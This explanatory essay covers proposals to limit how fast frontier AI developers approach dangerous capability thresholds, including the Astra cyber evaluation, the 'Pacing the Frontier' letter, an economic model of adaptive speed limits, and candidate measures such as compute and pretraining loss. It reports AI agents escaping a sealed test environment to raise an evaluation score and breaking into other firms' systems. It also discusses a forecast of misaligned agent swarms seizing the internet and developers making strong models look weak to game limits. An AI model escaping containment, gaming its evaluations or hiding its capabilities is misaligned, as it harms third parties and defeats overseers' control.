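# Limiting how fast AI developers may approach dangerous capability thresholds

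## Capability thresholds and the proposal to limit speed

Frontier models are the most capable AI models. Most of the companies that build them publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on what they will do as the models become dangerous. The framework ties levels of AI capability to safeguards, tests or halts. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (in hacking or biology, say) at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place or stop. A red line is a stricter threshold that nobody may cross, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

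The frameworks are fairly detailed about where the thresholds lie but much less detailed about how fast a developer may approach them. That gap became an active policy question in 2026. One way to fill it is a speed limit, a rule restricting how much a measure of AI capability, or an input to it, may rise in a given time. "Pacing", common since July 2026, is the umbrella term for deliberately moderating the speed of frontier development.

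### One threshold and what it set off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model at Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity level in many hardened real-world systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only the goal.

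Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. They set the model tasks that stand in for the harm, give it the tools an attacker would have, and count how often it succeeds. Automated benchmarks are easy to repeat, while expert testing takes more resources but uses more realistic targets. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI used both on its model Astra in the summer of 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws, but a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do. Some of the answers may also have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested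 it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the host machine, and on the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

Passing a test like this proves that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better prompting or tools might have drawn the ability out. A developer that takes its threshold seriously therefore has to act before it is sure, as OpenAI did here. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and had put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it had also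 trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cyber work. The threshold delayed parts of the work and led to real safeguards. But the company, which wanted to ship the model, also decided when the safeguards were sufficient, on the advice of a group of its own leaders.

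### Level, speed and pause

Suppose a dangerous ability had a reliable scale from 0 to 100, with a developer's best model at 50 and the capability threshold at 80.

A limit on level would prohibit any model with a capability level of 80 or above unless specified safeguards are in place. Most existing frameworks work this way. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, the company could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the matching safeguards were ready. Such a rule doesn't restrict how quickly a developer moves from 50 to 80, whether in two years or two weeks.

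A speed limit could cap the rise in capability at 5 points a quarter, so that a developer would need at least a year and a half to get from 50 to 80. The cap applies equally at 55 and 75. On its own, though, it doesn't forbid any level, so a developer could pass 80 with no safeguards if it went slowly enough. Anyone who wants a speed limit for safety will normally want a limit on level too, perhaps with a hold point at 80, where work stops until the developer has passed specified checks.

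Under a full pause, the developer stays at 50 until somebody lifts the pause. Arithmetically, this is a speed limit of zero, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes calls for a pause this way in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In practice the two policies differ greatly, because a pause needs a condition for ending it, while a speed limit can run indefinitely.

A speed limit need not mean slower progress than today's. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". For example, if models now gain 5 points a quarter and automated research would raise that to 40, a limit of 10 would cut that rate by three quarters and still allow twice the present speed.

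People use the word "pacing" for different rules. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. The first of the group's four options is a temporary pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the same word but expressly excludes halting model training.

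### What the scale might stand for

Nobody has a reliable scale from 0 to 100 for AI capability, so a real speed limit has to apply to something auditors can measure. The candidate measures behave differently.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much computation as before, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen twelvefold. It measures what goes into a model, and some frameworks have used it to set how much developers may scale up between rounds of dangerous-capability tests.

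Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text or code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts material it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, and the loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence of a single underlying predictor, so progress on the predictor is what to watch.

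A capability index merges many benchmarks into a single scale; the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the finished model, including whatever developers add after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Under a speed limit on pretraining loss, the step from GPT-4o to o3 would have counted as almost no progress.

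Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. It ranges from routine assistance, such as writing code for researchers, to full automation of the research. Each new model can shorten the work on the next, so progress may accelerate without anyone having decided that it should. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its policy's threshold for AI research and development, which is worded in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress. The threshold attaches consequences to a model capable of causing that doubling, so it is a rule about capability level and does not cap the rate of progress.

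### From the pause letter to pacing

The first widely noticed demand to slow AI development was for a full pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted powerful systems to be developed only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", with greater confidence required for systems with larger potential effects (text reproduced by the Longterm Wiki).

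*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the early calls for a moratorium did not tie the pause to any test. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Unlike the moratorium, this kind of pause would let work continue until a measurement found such capabilities.

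The companies adopted the conditional version. Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched capability levels with protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these documents. Anthropic has since substantially rewritten its policy. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the Safety Levels have moved to an appendix, and the main text covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports.

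Events in the summer of 2026 made the speed of AI development a central concern. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents reached the internet and got into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company chose those intervals itself, and it conceded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current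 framework.

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it in full with 1,224 signatures; by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it, the count was 1,324. Pachocki and Amodei signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace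 the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, and their letter contains no rate, no measure and no trigger for using the tools once they exist. This helps explain why so many people signed, since they disagree about what should come next. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that they were not in favour of stopping, while a colleague thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but not that they agree on a speed. The signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up only about 4% of those companies' staff, according to a count that used totals from LinkedIn.

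Others thought it was already time to slow down. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' earlier promises to halt at critical levels and demanding that they keep those promises.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block the release of models that fail, modeled on aviation safety. These measures address the level of capability a model has reached rather than how fast its developer got there. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons.

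One claim is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Figures that OpenAI published two months later are consistent with the claimed speed-up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The loss curve alone cannot show how much of the change is due to AI doing the research.

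The other reason is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the incident but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is based on judgement, and the essay gives no calculation for it.

The plan has three steps:

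1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

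Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models of that day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a powerful one might go wrong. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger. This argument for slowing down depends on developers using the extra time for that work.

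Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race is a recipe for the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and doubted that the industry should police itself. That objection concerns who sets the limit and doesn't challenge the case for having one. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and had included speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in his five principles for legislation. Such a limit could be a waiting period before a new model may help build the next.

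None of this yet shows that a speed limit is needed. Suppose that the developer in the earlier example, now at 50, has a threshold at 80 that is exactly right, and that it will honour it. If it reaches 80 before its safeguards are ready, it will stop and wait. A fast climb then seems to do no harm, and it is unclear what a speed limit would add.

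## Why limit speed as well as level

That objection is sound if the threshold is right, the tests are accurate and the developer keeps its word. A speed limit would then only delay any benefits from the models at 60 and 70. An argument for a speed limit has to show that the real situation differs from this case in some way that depends on speed.

### Braking distance

One reason to limit speed as well as level is that stopping may not go to plan. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a scheme in which outside auditors halt a company if its argument that a model is safe doesn't convince them. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down sooner, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

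The faster a developer's models gain capability, the further they overshoot a threshold before a halt takes effect. Suppose the halt takes effect a month after a model reaches 80. A developer that gains 5 points a quarter would overshoot by less than 2 points, while one that gains 40 would overshoot by about 13.

Stopping at 70 instead works if someone has a good idea of how fast capability will rise. Ten points takes six months at 5 points a quarter, but about three weeks at 40. As AI takes over more of the research, the developer may not know in advance which of these speeds it will face. A speed limit makes the margin last as long as its designers intended.

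The cliff analogy fits best where crossing a threshold does damage that nobody can undo. It fits less well where a developer can still respond afterward, as OpenAI did when it added safeguards after Astra had probably crossed the Critical line. Westover's main example of irreversible damage is theft. A company close to a dangerous model has something worth stealing, either the model or the recipe for it, even if it never deploys anything. If someone steals a copy, the company can't get it back by halting development.

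### Time for everyone else

A capability threshold applies to what one developer's model can do, but everyone else also has to adjust to each advance below it. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that they already can't keep up. Cyberdefenders may still be dealing with Anthropic's Mythos when an openly downloadable equivalent arrives. A new generation of models can appear in less time than it takes to pass a bill. Some bills in Congress rely on regular reports from the companies, but a great deal could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

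Rapid progress can do harm even if no model crosses a threshold. A model at level 65 that is good at finding software flaws may do little harm if defenders have already fixed everything a model at level 60 could find, but it may do a lot if the level 60 model came out only three weeks earlier and they are still patching.

A supporter of pure level rules could answer that the threshold should then depend on the state of the defences, and perhaps it should. But a threshold that rises only as fast as defenders can keep up is in effect a speed limit.

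Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose every substantive safety requirement and still want slower progress, because it gives people time to react and so reduces the need for other interventions. Leicht expects that if politicians become alarmed and have no workable way to slow development, they will shut down a lab or two or ban new models outright, which may be worse for the industry than pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, offers readers who want AI sooner the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The case for pacing as a way to avoid harsher measures rests on a political forecast that could be wrong. A government that has set up a system to limit the speed of development might find it easier to stop development altogether.

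### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The discussion so far has treated the danger as known. In practice, nobody knows whether 80 is the right threshold, or whether models above it would be mostly harmful. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model built around this uncertainty.

In the model, a firm chooses the level of a technology in each period, meaning how far to develop it or how widely to deploy it. The technology is either good or bad, and a higher level increases society's gain if it is good and society's loss if it is bad. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the odds that it is good and learns more in two ways. Learning by doing means raising the level and seeing what happens, while learning by waiting means keeping the level fixed as new facts emerge over time. The two can interact because a side effect of a high level may appear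 only after some time.

Learning by doing may leave society stuck with a dangerous technology at scale, because the level can never go down. Learning by waiting postpones the gains, and later gains are worth less in the model than earlier ones.

The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It prefers outcomes that are better for society, but it gives too much weight to the gains relative to the harms, so it is too willing to take risks. (Its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's.) The reason might be that outsiders bear part of the harm, or that the firm takes an outsized share of the gains.

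The regulator may charge the firm according to any schedule based on the firm's path so far and on what the regulator knows. That allows for taxes, fixed caps and much else. An adaptive speed limit is one such schedule. Write L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … ≤ L_T for a series of caps, one for each period up to the last, T. Each cap may depend on what the regulator has learned by then. In period t the firm pays

- nothing, if its level is at or below L_t;
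- an infinite penalty, if its level is above L_t.

The best caps are the levels the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

This differs from a rule such as "5 points a quarter". The caps depend on news, so they can jump after good news or stop rising after bad. Unused room also carries over, so a firm that stayed far below the cap in one period may go straight up to it in the next. Strictly, these caps are a moving ceiling on the level. Someone worried mainly about sudden jumps would also need to limit the size of each step.

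### The model with numbers

A simple example has two periods and technology levels from 0 to 10. In each period, each unit of level is worth +1 to society if the technology is good (probability 0.8) and −3 if it is bad. Reaching level 1 in the first period reveals whether the technology is good or bad before the second period starts. The level can't come down, and for simplicity later payoffs aren't discounted.

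A unit is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per period on average. Going straight to 10 yields 2 per period, or 4 in total.

Holding at 1 yields only 0.2 in the first period. In the second, the firm moves to 10 if the news is good, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8, and stays at 1 if the news is bad, which subtracts 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The total is 7.6, nearly twice as much as rushing yields.

Now suppose the firm bears a third of the harm, so that a bad unit costs it 1 instead of 3. By its own reckoning a unit is worth 0.6 a period. Rushing gives it 12 and holding gives it 8.4, so it rushes. (It would hold of its own accord only if it bore more than two thirds of the harm.)

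| Path | Society, if good | Society, if bad | Society, on average | Firm, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to 10 | 20 | −60 | 4 | 12 |
| Hold at 1, then decide | 11 | −6 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Permanent cap at 1 | 2 | −6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The adaptive speed limit here is a cap of 1 in the first period, followed by a cap of 10 after good news or 1 after bad. A permanent cap at 1 yields only 0.4, because society accepts a slower first period to get the information and then never uses it.

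### The two theorems

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each possible rule by the worst result it could give society, across every way the firm might learn and every set of preferences the model allows. They prove that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit with the caps described above (Theorem 1).

The proof has two halves. The first shows that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself (7.6 in the example), because the firm might know exactly what the regulator knows, and in that case no rule can do better. The second half shows that the speed limit always delivers at least this much. The firm can't go above the caps, but it may choose to stay below them. A firm that likes to gamble would hold back only if it had learned something worrying or wanted to keep its options open in case bad news arrived. Society has even more reason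 to want the firm to hold back in those cases, because the firm gives too little weight to the harm.

Suppose the firm in the example has private tests and knows from the start whether the technology is good. If it is bad, even a third of the harm is enough to keep the firm at 0. If it is good, the firm follows the caps. Society then gets 8.8 on average instead of 7.6.

A tax can't give the same guarantee as the cap. The firm gains 0.4 overall from each unit above 1 in the first period, so a tax of 0.5 on each such unit would stop it from rushing. But a firm that bears almost none of the harm gains nearly 0.8 per unit, so it would pay the tax and rush anyway. A regulator that knew exactly how the firm weighed gains against harms could set the right tax, but the cap works without that knowledge.

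Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator would stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not switch to another that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A rule can fail because the firm, knowing that the regulator may give way, speeds up or stalls to influence later decisions. It can also fail because the regulator has since ruled out the scenario that justified the rule, or no longer wants to follow through once the technology has advanced.

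Some other rules match the speed limit's guarantee. For example, the regulator could keep the same caps and add a bonus of 3 for reaching level 1 in the first period. But a firm that privately knows the technology is bad would then climb to level 1, because the bonus exceeds the 2 it would lose over the two periods, and society would lose 6. The regulator would do better to cancel the bonus, so the rule is not time-consistent. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee.

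This matters for policy because governments often go back on unpopular rules. A regulator that promised a permanent cap at 1 and then got good news would give up 9 in the second period by keeping its promise. Firms and investors can work that out too. Under the adaptive limit, the regulator never has to make a promise it will later regret.

An extension of the model covers the more familiar reason for going slowly, which is to buy time for safeguards. In it, a bad technology can become good as people develop defences, laws or better safety methods, and this happens no faster at high levels than at low ones. Both theorems still hold once the caps are recalculated. Suppose that in the example a bad technology held at level 1 has a 50% chance of becoming safe before the second period, and one at level 10 has no chance. Holding is then worth 8.9, and rushing is still worth 4.

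### What the theorems assume

The model has only one firm. A rival outside the regulator's reach could go to 10 on its own, and society would still bear the harm.

The regulator must also be able to observe the capability level, since the penalty depends on it. Whether it can do this for AI depends on which measure it uses. A regulator tracking only pretraining loss would have missed the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

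A more demanding assumption is that the regulator can work out the right path, which requires knowing the odds, the size of the harms and having some idea of how quickly evidence will arrive. If the probability that the technology is good rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example, rushing is worth 12 and holding only 9.3, so the best "speed limit" lets the firm go straight to 10. Rushing becomes the better choice once the probability passes six sevenths, or about 0.86. Experts on AI disagree by far more than the gap between 0.8 and 0.9, so two regulators who both accept the theorems could reasonably choose opposite policies. Theorem 1 shows that a speed limit is the right kind of rule for this problem, but not that the limit should slow anyone down.

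The case for a speed limit also depends heavily on irreversibility. If the firm could drop back to 0 after bad news, going straight to 10 would be worth 10 and holding at 1 only 8.2. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded or make researchers forget a method. So the case for a speed limit is stronger for steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights.

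The model doesn't support stopping altogether, either. With even odds, going straight to 10 loses 20 on average and a ban yields 0, while holding at 1 and then deciding still yields 2.5, because society learns about the risk by doing a little. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They leave open where the limits should lie, who should set them and how to enforce them.

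### What delay costs

A speed limit will often look like a mistake in hindsight. In the example, the technology is good four times out of five, and in those cases society loses 9 by holding back. The limit is worthwhile because it saves society 54 in the fifth case.

The loss from slowing AI could be large. Amodei argues for slower progress, but he expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, a year's delay would also harm people whose diseases could have been cured in that time.

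Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, tries to weigh these costs against the benefits in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety work takes time, even if AIs do most of it, and that a developer that builds the next system before making it safe may cause a catastrophe. He therefore wants society at least to "build the brakes", meaning gain the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

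Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk from misaligned AI and on the risks people face while they wait. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose that safe superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would remove both risks. Each year of delay would then leave people exposed to them for another year. On these figures, someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future should accept another year of delay if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today would need a cut of about 1 percentage point.

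If the risk is 10% and a year of alignment work lowers it to 8%, that year is worth it both for people now alive and for the long future. If another year lowers it only to 7.7%, the second year is still worth it for the long future but not for people now alive. The case for a delay therefore depends on how fast the risk falls. Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, reaches a similar conclusion from the interests of present people alone. Even if the initial risk were 99%, Bostrom would support a slowdown of a few years at most, and only once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safe.

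Carlsmith thinks a reduction of 0.1 to 1 point a year would be quite easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation depends mainly on this estimate, which is a guess, since nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes. The background risks may also change. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, each year of waiting becomes more dangerous, but AI tools too weak to be a threat themselves might make waiting safer.

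The same reasoning counts against some advocates of restraint. Carlsmith criticises those who would slow down even for a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast safety is improving, and those who would lift restraint only after a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus. Carlsmith prefers restraint in stages to one long pause. Developers would face checks at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to pass them, and the standards could change if less careful projects were catching up. This is closer to a series of hold points than to a speed limit, but the test for each extra month is still whether it removes more risk than it adds.

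These calculations assume that restraint works perfectly and can end at the right moment. In practice it may not, and Carlsmith worries most that international versions would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. Restraint can also create an overhang, a store of unused progress that is released all at once when the restraint ends, causing the kind of sudden jump a speed limit is meant to prevent. A limit that lets progress continue creates less overhang than a pause, but the overhang would still grow if the limit applied only to finished models while researchers kept improving their methods.

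### Lost momentum

Some people fear that a slowdown would never end. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on rapidly growing investment, which depends on investors' confidence. If they lost it, investment would be hard to restart, and the only progress left would come from slow improvements in computer chips. A pause would therefore probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and progress. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

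Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and thinks the risk of a very long stop is low. Grace also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

Neither of them has much evidence, and both are writing about stopping. A speed limit that still allows twice the present rate of progress gives investors less reason to leave than a stop would, but it might still hurt companies that borrowed expecting ten times the present rate. The momentum argument is stronger for tighter limits, and it is a reason to announce the limit well in advance.

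### Early or late

The most practical objection is that time is more useful near the danger threshold. Better models give researchers more to study and can do some of the safety work themselves. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that a careful company needs a lead over its rivals so it can delay when a risky situation comes up. If the leaders stopped now, the others would catch up. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post; Decker says the views are independent of the sponsorship.) Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so on that view using up the lead today would bring little benefit.

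Westover concedes part of this, agreeing that it might be better to continue until models can help secure the companies' systems and then pause. But Westover doubts that the pause would come. A promise to stop later is hard to believe, while a company can show that it is serious by accepting the disadvantages of slowing down now. Governments also need time to reach an agreement, and a halt triggered by a positive test result may leave them too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly as a signal to China. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead.

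The two sides disagree mainly about politics, specifically whether companies and governments can be trusted to slow down sharply at 75. Delay does the most good at that point, so most of it should come then if they can be trusted to do it. Otherwise, some of it has to come earlier, even though it is less useful.

A speed limit can do some of both. At a steady 5 points a quarter, the climb from 50 to the threshold at 80 takes 18 months, and the last 10 points take six of them. If the limit is instead 10 points a quarter up to 70 and 2.5 after that, the climb can still take 18 months, but the last 10 points take at least a year. Everyone would know the schedule from the start, and the developer would already be under a limit when the tighter one took effect. This schedule needs a scale on which an auditor can tell 70 from 75.

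## Choosing the measure whose growth is limited

A speed limit needs a speedometer, and a good one passes four tests:

- It tracks danger. When models become more able to do harm, the reading rises, and bigger changes produce bigger rises.
- Auditors can read it early, ideally before anyone uses the new model. A reading that comes after the model is finished can only show that the developer has already broken the limit.
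- It is comparable across developers. Otherwise the same limit is loose for one company and tight for another.
- It is hard to game. Companies usually want high scores, so most worries about cheating on AI tests concern scores that are too high. Under a speed limit, a developer gains by making a strong model look weak.

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows the figure before training starts, an operation means the same thing at every company, and a large run needs chips and electricity that are hard to hide. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

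The compute used in a single training run no longer tracks a model's capability well. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Machine Heart), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above that line, even if it put no restraint on its research. Computing power still matters a great deal, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

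In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new laws were based on the assumption that better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation each time it answers a question. Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's later figures suggest otherwise, but the warning about the laws has held up.

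Effective compute is the actual amount of computation times a multiplier that accounts for better algorithms. To estimate the multiplier, a developer can train small models with its old and new methods and compare how much computation each method needs to reach the same pretraining loss. It can do this before a large training run, so it still gets an early estimate. But each developer calculates the multiplier from its own baseline, and a multiplier that holds for small models may not hold for large ones. If the comparison uses pretraining loss, effective compute also has most of the problems that loss has as a measure.

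### Calculating pretraining loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or part of a word). It does the same for every token in the test text, and the final result is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

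Suppose a test has only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is their average, 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI's test text is a fixed set of code from its own codebase, held out of training. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI has published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. Perplexity fell only from about 2.5 for GPT-4o to about 2.1 for the November model.

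Private code is a sensible choice because a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the public internet. But it is also narrow, so a company could lower this loss by training on more code without making its models better at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

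### Pachocki's case and its four weak points

Pachocki starts from the result in information theory that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. The better a program can guess what comes next, the less it needs to store. Understanding what a proof or a piece of software is doing helps a program guess the next line. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

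Loss has practical advantages for this purpose. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't max out the way ExploitBench did with Astra. It can also serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is earlier than any test of the finished model.

Pachocki also concedes four weaknesses listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026): losses are hard to compare across companies, they are not tied to evaluations that anyone can act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

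Companies' losses are hard to compare partly because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage of code equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 200. If one company cuts the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the other cuts it into 200 longer tokens, its loss is 1.00. Dividing by characters instead gives both companies 0.20, but companies also use different test texts. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this difference doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's own caution that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

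Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. Mowshowitz would start without one, because the first thing to watch is how each company's models compare with its own earlier ones. That comparison is enough to see whether a company is speeding up, but not to set the same limit for two companies. Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. For example, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this.

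The weak connection between loss and practical evaluations is harder to fix. An auditor who learns that a model's loss fell from 0.76 to 0.73 can't tell from this whether the model can now write a working exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, but its minimum is unknown. This makes the problem worse, because a drop of 0.01 near the minimum might mean much more than it does today.

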